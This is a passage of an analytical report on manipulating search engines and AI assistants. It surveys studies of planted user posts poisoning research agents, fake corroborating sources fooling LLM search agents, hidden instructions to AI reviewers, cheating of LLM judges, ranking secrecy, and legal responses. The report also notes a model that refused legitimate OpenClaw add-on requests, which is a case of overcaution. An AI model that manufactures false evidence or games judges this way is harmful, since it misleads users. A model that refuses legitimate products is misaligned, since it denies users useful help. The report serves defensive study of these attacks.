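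Another test, SAGEO Arena, made pages compete to be retrieved as well as cited. When only the body of a page was rewritten, it appeared in the top 20 results about 9% less often on average, and 16% less often in the top ten after a second round of ranking. Final citations fell by 6%. Wording that helps a page get cited by the model that writes the answer can therefore make the page less likely to be retrieved.

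Martinez reviewed 45 studies and concluded in July 2026 that none had shown a technique with a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether AI search finds a page or on what users do next. This is good evidence against claims that GEO works reliably, but weaker evidence that AI search resists gaming, because few of the studies measured retrieval. Many of the methods also only restyle an existing page, while a dishonest publisher can invent facts, reviews and the sources that support them.

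### Planted posts in research agents

A research agent is an AI system that runs many searches on a question and writes a long report from what it finds. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that running more searches often does not protect users from a planted page, because different searches on a topic keep returning the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to.

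The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, through three open research agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For each agent and topic, they found the user-written page that came up most often. They then added about 13 words promoting something fictitious to the short extract the agent received from that page. They made the change inside their own software, so nothing false went onto the web.

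In the table, the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the fake after retrieving it | Named the fake overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

Giving the agents whole threads helped only a little. The researchers put a longer passage at the end of three threads per topic, where it made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. When the agents retrieved an altered thread, they still named the fake in 30% to 53% of reports. In another test, on 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

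All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these rates may overstate the risk with newer models. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial research agents, because that would have meant publishing false claims, but they counted how often those agents cite pages from large user-written sites. Such pages made up 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, while OpenAI Deep Research cited them only three times in 176 reports. The two products may therefore differ greatly in their exposure to planted posts.

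The obvious defences had drawbacks. Filtering out unnatural text would have made things worse, because the planted passages were more fluent than genuine posts. Excluding eight large user-written sites blocked the attack on Co-STORM and lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score captures what readers lose when a report leaves out first-hand experience.

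### False evidence works better than hidden commands

Newer models are much better at ignoring instructions hidden in a page. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models could search the web, but the researchers replaced one or three of the top results with pages promoting a chosen brand. The table shows how often, on average, the 13 models recommended that brand.

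| What the researchers planted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% |
| Hidden false claims | 2.4% |
| A promotional search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

This result partly supports the hope that better models make faking harder. A publisher can no longer expect to succeed by adding a line of hidden text. But models that ignore instructions planted in a page may still rely on false evidence there, because it can look exactly like the evidence they should use.

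Planting several sources that agreed with each other was especially effective. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one planted source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference. It is reasonable to give several sources more weight than one repeated source, but the model could not detect that the same person had written all of them. The vendor that Liu and colleagues hired delivered 13 posts for $14, so faking this agreement can be very cheap.

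Models varied widely in how often they recommended the planted brand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did 0.8% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did 31.4% of the time. Within the Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, larger models were harder to fool than smaller ones. On this evidence alone, one could reasonably expect stronger models to solve most of the problem.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, obtained a very different ranking. They collected real search results for 225 products, mostly in Chinese, and replaced the leading brand's name in the top three pages with an invented one. The 12 models they tested recommended the fake between 13.3% and 73.8% of the time. Four models appear in both studies:

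| Model | Planted promotional pages | Brand name changed in real pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 13.3% |

The model that did worst in one test did best in the other. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noticed that the planted pages looked coordinated, but a genuine review with one name changed shows few signs of coordination. The models in the first test could search again, while Luo and Chen gave theirs ten fixed pages. Luo and Chen also counted an attack as successful whenever the fake appeared anywhere in a list of recommendations, and it ranked first in only 57% of those cases. Neither test gives a general measure of how hard a model is to fool, so a developer who tested only one kind of attack could easily draw the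 wrong conclusion.

The models' prior knowledge seems to have mattered more than their size. On average, they recommended invented restaurants and other dining options 82% of the time, but invented phones and computers only 23%. To measure prior knowledge, the researchers asked six models for recommendations without showing them any pages. The models were harder to fool in categories where they named the same real brands as one another. A model's knowledge of the main phone makers gives it a reason to reject an unknown one at the top of every list, but it may have no such reason to reject an unknown restaurant.

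Two tests from November 2026 suggest that assistants also miss fakes that a careful shopper might catch. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips. Only Claude Opus never did. A study by the company Podqi, covered in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), tested live chatbots with real websites. When asked where to buy products from about 151 brands, Perplexity showed risky shops in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The chatbots recommended the risky shop in 57% of those answers and warned the user away in only 9%. Smaller brands were the most affected, which fits the idea that models are easier to fool where they know less.

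### Whether further checking helps

A person who doubts a review can look for other evidence. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents do the same. The researchers collected 72,039 real web pages and added 770 false ones promoting invented brands. Each false claim came in three versions. The weakest only asserted the claim, the next placed it in a natural-looking guide or ranking, and the strongest added ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm it.

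Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions at each grade, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that urged caution. The table gives results for four of the agents, counting only runs in which the agent came across the fake brand. Each cell shows how often the agent recommended the brand, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the cautionary one.

| Agent | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or ranking | Claim with false support |
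|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% → 17% | 39% → 20% | 52% → 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33% → 33% | 48% → 49% | 47% → 43% |
| Kimi-K3 | 38% → 11% | 32% → 24% | 36% → 19% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59% → 55% | 64% → 52% | 65% → 47% |

With the ordinary prompt, even the best of the ten agents recommended a fake brand with false support 32% of the time. A prompt urging caution helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 considerably but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6-sol.

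The researchers then measured how often agents checked what they had read. A check counted only if the agent searched for independent information about the fake brand and opened a new page the researchers had not planted. Agents did this in about 2% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 17% with the cautionary one. They checked equally often at all three grades, but the share of runs that ended in a recommendation rose from 29% for bare claims to 39% for claims with false support.

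Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to recovery, but their data suggest that checking may work fairly well after an agent has made a mistake, and that agents seldom do it. With the cautionary prompt, they could identify only 23 runs in which an agent first accepted the fake brand and then found independent evidence. The agent dropped the brand in 17 of these. This reading is tentative because the sample is small and includes no runs from GPT-5.6-sol, whose intermediate reasoning was not visible.

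Studies disagree about whether extra reasoning helps. Bi and colleagues found that two models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, recommended fake brands 9 to 20 percentage points more often with reasoning switched off. Luo and Chen found the opposite with two smaller models, which recommended fakes 9 and 18 points more often when they reasoned. Their cautionary prompt also backfired, raising the success rate of fakes by 10.5 points on average and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

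One possible explanation is that reasoning helps when a model can look for new evidence. The agents that Bi and colleagues tested could open more pages. The models in the other study could only reason longer about the same ten pages, three of which named the same invented brand. Luo and Chen suggest that telling a model to distrust unfamiliar brands made it consider the fake brand, which it would otherwise have ignored. Their models also made up support that appeared nowhere in the altered pages, such as claims that online communities often recommended the fake product.

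Caution has drawbacks even when it works. In the study by Bi and colleagues, the cautionary prompt made agents process about 25% more text and made all ten give less useful answers. Luo and Chen tried keeping a brand only if at least four of the ten pages mentioned it. This removed 90% of the fakes but also 63% of legitimate recommendations. Putting edited publications and shops ahead of user-written pages discarded nothing but lowered the success rate of fakes only from 50% to 42%.

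Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score had a similar downside. Chen and colleagues asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, with no planted pages in the results. In eight of ten cases it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or the use of its add-ons, and it gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but when the researchers planted pages about add-ons that did not exist, it recommended them every time and supplied the command to install them. An assistant that rejects every unfamiliar product is very hard to fool with an invented one, but it also rejects legitimate new products.

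### Language models as judges

Early language-model judges were easy to exploit, even though they read everything they graded. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same reply to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which one language model compares answers from two others. They designed the reply to confuse the judge about what it was grading, and it answered none of the questions. Its length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%. A program that only checked for words from the question would have rejected it, so a judge that reads can fail in ways that a simpler one does not.

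People soon tried this outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. The text was white or extremely small, so human readers could not easily see it. The instructions show that some researchers expected reviewers to rely on AI, but they don't show whether any paper received a better review.

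Newer models would probably resist such crude commands better. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, hidden instructions worked only 0.3% of the time, although those models were recommending products, not grading papers. In the same study, GPT-5.4-mini rated the credibility of each agent's answer from 0 to 1, without being told whether the researchers had planted anything. Answers that resisted the planted brand averaged 0.79, and those that recommended it averaged 0.39. A judge can therefore often detect a problem from the answer alone.

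Models were worse at judging themselves. For questions about consumer technology, Chen and colleagues compared the outside judge's ratings with each model's rating of its own answers:

| Judge | Answers that resisted | Answers that recommended the planted brand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The model that wrote the answer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

A platform that asks its assistant to check its own work would therefore miss much of what a second model could catch. But nobody had written these answers to fool the judge. If a platform used such a judge to decide what to publish, people would start writing for it, as Zheng and colleagues did for AlpacaEval. The result shows how well a judge detects mistakes by a model that someone has misled, and the judge could do much worse against a direct attack.

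### Whether better models favour platforms or publishers

Publishers can use the same models as platforms, and researchers already do. Bi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write their false pages, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini. Better models make convincing text easier for everyone to produce, so a platform gains only if it improves at detecting fakes faster than publishers improve at making them.

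Publishers can also test their pages before they publish. Suppose a platform's model accepts 30% of a publisher's fake reviews. On average, the publisher needs about three drafts to find one that works. If a better model accepts only 1%, the average rises to 100 drafts. But if each draft costs one cent to write and test, the expected cost of a successful fake rises only from about three cents to a dollar. With 300 drafts, which cost $3, the publisher has a 95% chance of finding one that works.

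This example overstates the publisher's chances. It assumes that the publisher can test drafts on the platform's own model, that each draft has an independent chance of success, and that a draft that works once will keep working. In practice, AI answers vary from one run to the next, and the search system still has to retrieve the page. Still, the example shows why a low success rate in a study with one fixed set of fakes may not last. Luo and Chen describe their own rates as lower bounds because they did not search for the most effective fakes.

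Platforms have advantages too. They can compare millions of pages and accounts, while a publisher sees mostly its own. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject and near-identical posts on several sites at once, but did not test how well this works. Platforms can also improve retrieval, which had a large effect on how often attacks succeeded in the research-agent tests. If STORM had retrieved the altered pages half as often, the fake would have appeared in about 19% of its reports instead of 37%, even if the model were no better at recognising it.

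Whether AI systems that read the content are harder to fool probably depends on what a publisher has to fake. A more capable model gives the platform an advantage when the text itself shows quality, as a clear explanation does. It helps much less when a publisher claims to have tested a product, because no reader can verify that from the text alone. A model with more knowledge may recognise that a bicycle in a review does not exist, but it cannot tell whether a product said to have launched last week is real.

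For such claims, the assistant needs evidence that the publisher cannot produce by writing another page, such as a purchase record or results from a laboratory the platform already trusts. A publisher could try to fake that evidence too, but this would be far harder than writing another page.

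## Does it help to keep the scoring rule secret?

Publishers who can test drafts against a platform's algorithm gradually learn what it rewards. Most platforms try to slow this by keeping the scoring rule secret and publishing only general advice. They argue that disclosing the rule would help manipulators. Critics reply that determined manipulators work out the rule anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps honest publishers ignorant and protects the platform from scrutiny.

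### A comparison with cryptography

Amit Singhal, then head of search quality at Google, gave a talk in 2008 about people who game search rankings. Daniel Tunkelang, of the search company Endeca, asked why Google relied on obscurity when security engineers avoid it, believing that a system should stay safe even if attackers know how it works. According to *Q&A with Amit Singhal*, Tunkelang's account on The Noisy Channel, Singhal answered that relevance is subjective, which makes transparency harder than it is in security. Tunkelang replied that subjectivity should make gaming harder. That would be true if each user could apply their own standard, because publishers would then have no single target.

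The comparison with cryptography is imperfect for other reasons too. A cipher's secrecy depends only on its key, a long random number, so engineers can publish everything else. An attacker's success is exactly defined, because the attacker either recovers the message or does not. With a well-designed cipher, even an almost correct key produces gibberish, so a failed guess doesn't reveal how close it was.

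A scoring rule has no separate key. Its weights have to produce good results, so a platform cannot replace them with random ones whenever somebody learns them. Publishers also learn from partial success, because a page that climbs from 40th place to 25th after an edit has probably changed in the right direction. Singhal was therefore right that search cannot simply copy cryptography, but it could not do so even if everyone agreed on what a good answer was.

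### How outsiders infer a rule from its results

Popular tactics can reveal how an algorithm works. Deepak P and colleagues note that keyword stuffing and hidden text were common in the 1990s, which suggests that the search engines of the time relied mainly on matching words. People affected by a secret rule can also pool their results. In Germany, campaigners asked the public to donate data to help reverse-engineer the credit scores produced by the company Schufa.

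A publisher can also run an experiment with two versions of a page that differ in one feature. Ranks fluctuate for many other reasons, but averaging over repeated tests reduces this noise. If σ is the standard deviation of a single result and the publisher tests each version n times, then:

standard error of the difference = σ × √(2/n)

Suppose the feature raises a page by one place on average, while other influences typically move it by five places. With one test of each version, the standard error is 7.1 places, which hides the effect. With 400 tests of each, it is 0.35 places, and the publisher has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. At one cent per test, the 800 tests cost $8. A platform could double the noise, for instance by randomising its ranking, but the publisher would then need four times as many tests, which would cost $32.

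This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and the rule stays the same. Repeating a search within the same minute adds little information, so a publisher needs to test with different queries or pages, or on different days. The platform may also notice the tests. An agency with hundreds of clients can overcome these problems more easily than a shop with one website, so secrecy can give the agency an advantage.

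Machine learning makes the scoring rule even easier to infer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes of a conversation between Nayak, Google's lawyers and an outside expert. According to the notes, a competitor could closely approximate Google's ranking without its ranking signals, and could approximate some of those signals from just hundreds of queries and their results. This supported Google's case against sharing data with competitors, but it also weakens the claim that hiding the formula provides much protection, since anyone can collect hundreds of search results. However, a model that imitates Google on ordinary pages may be wrong about pages designed to exploit Google's ranking, which are the ones a spammer cares about.

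### When secrecy makes a platform less accurate

A platform that hides its rule also loses the ability to predict how people will respond. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the effect of this on accuracy:

price of opacity = error rate when people must guess the rule − error rate when they know it

A positive price means that secrecy makes decisions worse. In the earlier test, candidates deserve to pass if their true score is at least 60, and each will fake up to 10 points to pass. The table assumes that they fake just enough to reach what they believe is the pass mark.

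| Actual pass mark | Mark candidates believe in | True scores that pass | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 60 and above | None |
| 70 | 69 | 70 and above | Rejects deserving candidates between 60 and 70 |
| 70 | 71 | 61 and above | Rejects deserving candidates between 60 and 61 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 and above | Accepts undeserving candidates between 50 and 60 |
| 60 | 59 | 60 and above | None |
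| 60 | 61 | 51 and above | Accepts undeserving candidates between 51 and 60 |

In the second row, candidates are wrong by only one point, but everyone who needed to fake falls just short. A platform that has raised its mark to allow for gaming relies on deserving candidates to game accurately. If the platform has not raised its mark, secrecy can help by making undeserving candidates miss.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a rule secret increases the error rate if secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the rule gets wrong when it is known. For example, if a known rule is wrong about 5% of people and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%, secrecy corrects errors for at most 5% and creates errors for at least 7%.

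Ghalme and colleagues then simulated the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender. Each simulated applicant tried to learn the rule from a sample of other applications and their outcomes. With small samples, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points and led the rule to reject roughly half of the qualified applicants it would otherwise have approved. Even with 4,096 examples each, the error rate rose by about 4 points. They point out that secrecy would hurt people with few connections to other borrowers, who would have fewer examples to learn from.

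The main simulation assumed that applicants left no margin for error. In the table's second row, a candidate with a true score of 65 could pass by aiming for 71 to be safe. Evidence from real people also points the other way. In the Kenyan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, secrecy helped even when the rule was designed to withstand manipulation, although participants had much less time to work out the rule than SEO agencies have.

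Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, also finds an advantage in secrecy, using a model of a firm whose algorithm learns from customers who adapt to it. The algorithm learns the policy that maximises the firm's long-run profit if customers cannot see what data it uses, but not if they can. The most profitable policy may not be best for customers, though, so this result explains why firms prefer secrecy better than it justifies it.

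### What people can do with the information

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that disclosing a signal causes harmful gaming only if the signal is loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about, people can change it easily enough, and changing it leads to worse decisions. A job applicant who learns that an algorithm favours tall people cannot become taller, but can challenge the assumption that height matters. A borrower who learns that late payments count against them may start paying on time and become a safer borrower.

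Disclosing what an algorithm predicts is also usually safe. Suppose a parole algorithm predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Prisoners cannot game the algorithm just by knowing this, but the public can object that an arrest is not the same as a violent crime. Cofone and Strandburg think that even disclosing the signals is often fairly safe if the weights stay secret, because people would have to change several signals at once without knowing how the algorithm combines them.

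That last argument is weaker for the web. A borrower has one credit history, which changes slowly, but a publisher can create hundreds of pages and use software to change many features at once. The CHASE simulation adjusted five features in each round. A list of signals is therefore more useful to a publisher than to a borrower, especially if the signals are easy to fake.

Firms that rely on weak signals have the most reason to fear gaming, but they also have the most to hide. Cofone and Strandburg argue that such firms can use the threat of gaming as an excuse for secrecy when they could develop better signals instead. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) likewise warns that concerns about gaming and trade secrets can mask self-interest. Because platforms have conflicts of interest, someone independent should check their claims that secrecy is necessary.

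Google discloses ranking signals when it wants publishers to respond to them. As mobile phones became popular, it told developers that sites designed for phones would rank higher in mobile searches. When a publisher made a page readable on a phone, the page scored better on this signal and was also easier for visitors to use.

### The 2024 documentation leak

In May 2024, the SEO specialists Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of internal Google search documentation that had appeared in a public code repository. The documentation listed about 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store, including a measure of a site's authority, records of clicks and data from the Chrome browser. Fishkin and King argued that this contradicted Google's public statements about what it used. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete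 or outdated information.

The leak gave outsiders a way to question Google's statements, but they could not reproduce its ranking system from the documents, which contained no weights and did not show which attributes affected results. The leak was therefore close to a real test of whether a list of signals is safe to disclose without weights, but no published study appears to have measured its effect on spam. Simply comparing search results from before and after the leak would not isolate that effect, because Google began enforcing its policy on site reputation abuse in the same month.

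### What the court ordered Google to share

The American antitrust case against Google raised the question of disclosure in another form. After finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, the court had to decide what would help competitors catch up. In September 2025, Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, ordered Google to share some data with "qualified competitors", but less than the government had wanted. U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) set out the details that December:

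| Google must share | Google may withhold |
|---|---|
| The address of each page in its search index, and which pages are duplicates | Its algorithms and ranking signals |
| When it first saw and last crawled each page, and a flag for the type of device | Its finished language models |
| A spam score for each page | Its advertising data |
| User data behind two ranking models, Glue and RankEmbed, with privacy safeguards | |

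Competitors can also license Google's results for searches by their own users in the United States, but not for queries generated by software. This stops them from using the licence to run large automated experiments on the ranking.

Google's strongest spam-related objection was to sharing its spam scores. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes a January 2026 affidavit in which Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, says that "fighting spam depends on obscurity". Reid warned that if the scores leaked from a competitor, spammers could look for legitimate sites with low spam scores, then buy or hack them. Suppose taking over a site costs $100 and one in ten escapes Google's filters, so each success costs $1,000 on average. If leaked scores helped spammers choose better targets and half escaped, the cost would fall to $200.

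Scores for a whole index could also help someone train a model to imitate Google's spam detector, then test new pages on it without Google noticing. This risk is real but depends on a leak, because the court did not order Google to publish the scores. The judgment forbids competitors to sell or share the data without permission. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also accepted Google's request that competitors requalify every year, because an audit might discover misuse too late. The government had argued that sharing the index posed no undue risk of reverse engineering. Neither side could cite a measured effect on spam from sharing data like this.

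Google has appealed and asked the trial court to suspend the sharing requirements in the meantime. Public Knowledge (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, filed a brief opposing the delay. The government has also appealed. It wants to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. They still disagree about how to carry out the order, and Google says the enforcers' proposals go further than the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

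### Which information is risky to disclose

Reid's argument is most convincing for spam detectors, which often look for traces that manipulators leave by accident, such as the bicycle network's same-day batches of articles. Manipulators who know what a detector looks for can easily change their habits without improving anything, but a publisher who learns that a platform rewards fast-loading pages has to make its pages faster to benefit.

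The risk therefore depends mainly on how cheaply a publisher can use the information without improving the page:

| Information | Risk from publishing it | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform means by a good answer | Low | Publishers know what to aim for, and critics can challenge the definition |
| Overall error rates, including how often the platform penalises honest sites | Low | Outsiders can judge whether the system is fair |
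| A list of signals without weights | Low if the signals are costly to fake, moderate if they are cheap | Outsiders can detect unfair or irrelevant signals |
| The reason for a particular penalty | Moderate, because spammers learn what gave them away | Honest publishers can correct mistakes or appeal |
| Exact weights | High if the signals are cheap to fake | Outsiders can check how the platform balances competing aims |
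| Current spam scores and detection tests | High | Researchers can look for errors and bias |

These ratings are judgements, since almost nobody has measured how disclosing each kind of information affects gaming. They also apply only to public disclosure. A platform can show its weights and spam scores only to independent auditors, who could then check whether it favours its own services or penalises honest sites by mistake. Google already explains what it means by a good result in its rater guidelines, but it publishes much less about how often its penalties are wrong.

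## What penalties, takedowns and laws have achieved

Platforms and governments also try to make gaming more expensive, by demoting pages, closing accounts, seizing websites and fining companies. The effect of a takedown depends largely on how fast the operator can replace what it loses:

cost of a takedown = price of the replacement + daily profit × days without income

Suppose an operator makes a profit of $500 a day. If a court seizes its web address, replacing it might cost $10 and take a day, for a total loss of $510, or only $10 if the operator has a spare ready. The operator can treat that as a routine expense. If a bank stops processing its card payments, finding another might cost $1,000 and take three weeks, for a total loss of $11,500, or 23 days' profit.

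### Seized websites and blocked payments

For *Search + Seizure* (2014), David Wang, Matthew Der and colleagues spent eight months following 52 campaigns that promoted shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. The campaigns planted pages, many of them on hacked websites, in Google's results for 16 brands to send visitors to the shops. To estimate sales, the researchers placed test orders and watched how quickly the order numbers rose.

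A campaign's sales tended to rise and fall with its visibility in search, which suggests that demoting its pages could hurt it. But Google's demotions and warnings missed many pages. Brand owners also persuaded courts to seize shops' web addresses. This closed individual shops but didn't stop the campaigns, which often sent visitors to new addresses.

In *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of email spam, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for parts of a spam operation that are harder to replace than web addresses. They collected nearly a billion spam-advertised links over three months, bought more than 100 products and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. An operator can register a new web address in minutes, but a new merchant account requires a bank willing to take the risk and often days or weeks of paperwork.

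*Priceless*, a 2012 paper by Damon McCoy and colleagues, describes what happened when companies acted on this idea. Brand owners made test purchases, identified the bank behind each sale and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. Banks then closed sellers' accounts. One person in the business complained online that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most, and some closed. Others found new banks, or screened customers to keep out test buyers, which also lost them genuine sales. Blocking payments made some of the surviving businesses less profitable, but it did not end spam.

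This method would be hard to use against GEO. Card networks could act because selling counterfeits broke their rules, but most GEO clients sell legal products and can pay an agency by bank transfer.

### How researchers mapped a GEO network

A more recent test involved the network that promoted a bicycle brand to Baidu's assistant. Tang and colleagues had ordered articles for a fictitious company, and they started with the two accounts that published them. They collected everything those accounts had published and used a language model to pick out the names of other likely clients. They then searched three Chinese platforms for those names, checked the accounts they found for signs of coordination, and repeated the process with the accounts they accepted as part of the network. They stopped searching a platform when new network accounts averaged less than 15% of the results over five searches.

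This produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and set aside 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts with 466,357 inferred promotional articles. They estimate that they found 66% to 90% of the accounts such searches could reach, depending on the platform.

The method recognises network accounts well but may also catch innocent ones. A person checked 72 accounts and judged 65 to be in the network. The method had identified 60 of those 65 as network accounts, but also five of the seven ordinary ones. Seven accounts are too few for a reliable error rate, so a platform would need a much larger check before closing accounts on this basis. The article labels are uncertain too, since only 11% of the promotional articles name an identified client in the title.

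To see how far the articles reached, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants about nine product categories that the network was targeting. They could retrieve 1,580 of the pages cited, and counted them in three ways:

| A cited page counts if | Share of cited pages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A network account wrote it | 4.5% | Misses copies on other websites |
| It also counts if its title closely matches a network article or its byline names a network account | 7.2% | Includes some genuine news reports |
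| It also counts if it names the client | 20% | Includes genuine coverage of the client |

The share ranges from 4.5% to 20% depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages, and it applies only to questions the network was trying to influence. By the strictest count, it was 18% for Baidu's Wenxin and zero for DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Tencent's Yuanbao.

A citation also does not prove that the cited article changed the answer. Assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of other answers, but some of that difference may arise because better-known brands appear more often in both genuine articles and answers.

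### After the March 2026 broadcast

Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that on 15 March 2026 the consumer-rights programme that invented the Apollo-9 wristband accused some GEO providers, before a national audience, of mass-producing false information to interfere with AI models. The programme used ranked lists as its main exhibit.

The share of promotional articles with ranking titles on the network's main Bilibili accounts fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with titles phrased as a shopper's question, such as which facial cleanser works best, rose from 14% to 22%. But the number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall.

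The broadcast may not explain the whole change, because the comparison starts three months earlier and many accounts came and went in between. Among 135 accounts with at least 20 promotional articles both before and after the broadcast, the share of ranking titles fell less, from 54% to 40%, and the typical account changed little. Tang and colleagues stress that they cannot tell from titles alone whether the network was evading scrutiny or its clients had started buying something else.

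The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings through August 2026, and they made up 87 of its 118 articles from March to August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 articles took other forms. Many were "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then presented the brand's supposedly real standing. Of the 27 accounts posting the new titles, 16 had posted rankings for the brand in August.

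This switch came as China's internet regulator published a bulletin criticising malicious GEO marketing. The timing suggests a link, but the researchers could not establish one.

The network's posting pattern may be more useful for detection than its articles' titles. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts that repeatedly posted the same titles on different platforms, typically 32 minutes apart. If each copy's date had been drawn at random from the dates of the client's other articles on that platform, the typical gap would have been 282 days. To hide this pattern, the network would have to publish more slowly or write more original articles, which is harder than changing a headline.

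### China's campaign and advertising rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI applications on 30 April 2026. Its second bulletin, on 2 September, listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning. According to Tang and colleagues, official action has targeted individual vendors and articles. They recommend pursuing agencies and their pools of accounts, because a single client's articles can come from almost 200 accounts.

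China had relevant laws before the campaign. In *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, Ge (2026) argues that regulators can apply existing rules on false publicity, advertising labels and unfair competition. Ge proposes judging GEO by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate, so the law would not need to ban it entirely.

However, the penalties may not reach the company that benefits. Under the Advertising Law, whoever publishes an advertisement that people cannot recognise as one can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). That could deter an established website, but an agency can post through accounts it expects to abandon, and the regulator first has to find out who runs them.

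In June 2026, the market regulator also issued a guide on advertisements that cite outside data. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explains that the guide targets companies that invent a narrow category and declare themselves first in it. Chinese law already restricts words such as "best" in advertising. Under the guide, a company cannot rely on an exemption for cited claims if, for example, its "No. 1" covers an area smaller than a province or a category narrower than the official industry classifications. This makes misleading "No. 1" claims riskier, but the bicycle campaign's "corrections" show how easily a publisher can promote a brand without a ranking title.

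Official penalties may also help by creating evidence written by someone other than the publisher. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants whether a stock-advisory firm promoted by the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the firm's regulatory record, although 20% cited a network article defending the firm. An agency can publish another favourable article much more easily than it can remove a regulator's decision. This was only one company, though, and most promoted products have no such record.

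### Google's spam policy and its updates

Google had long defined search spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems into ranking content highly. According to Search Engine Journal (2026), Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in search. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares the old and new wording and shows that Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses".

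Google says that sites breaking its policies may rank lower or disappear from results. This threat is serious for a company that has spent years building its website, but weaker for an agency that posts on a large site owned by someone else, because demoting the whole site would also punish its honest contributors. Google could demote individual articles instead, but the agency can write more to replace them.

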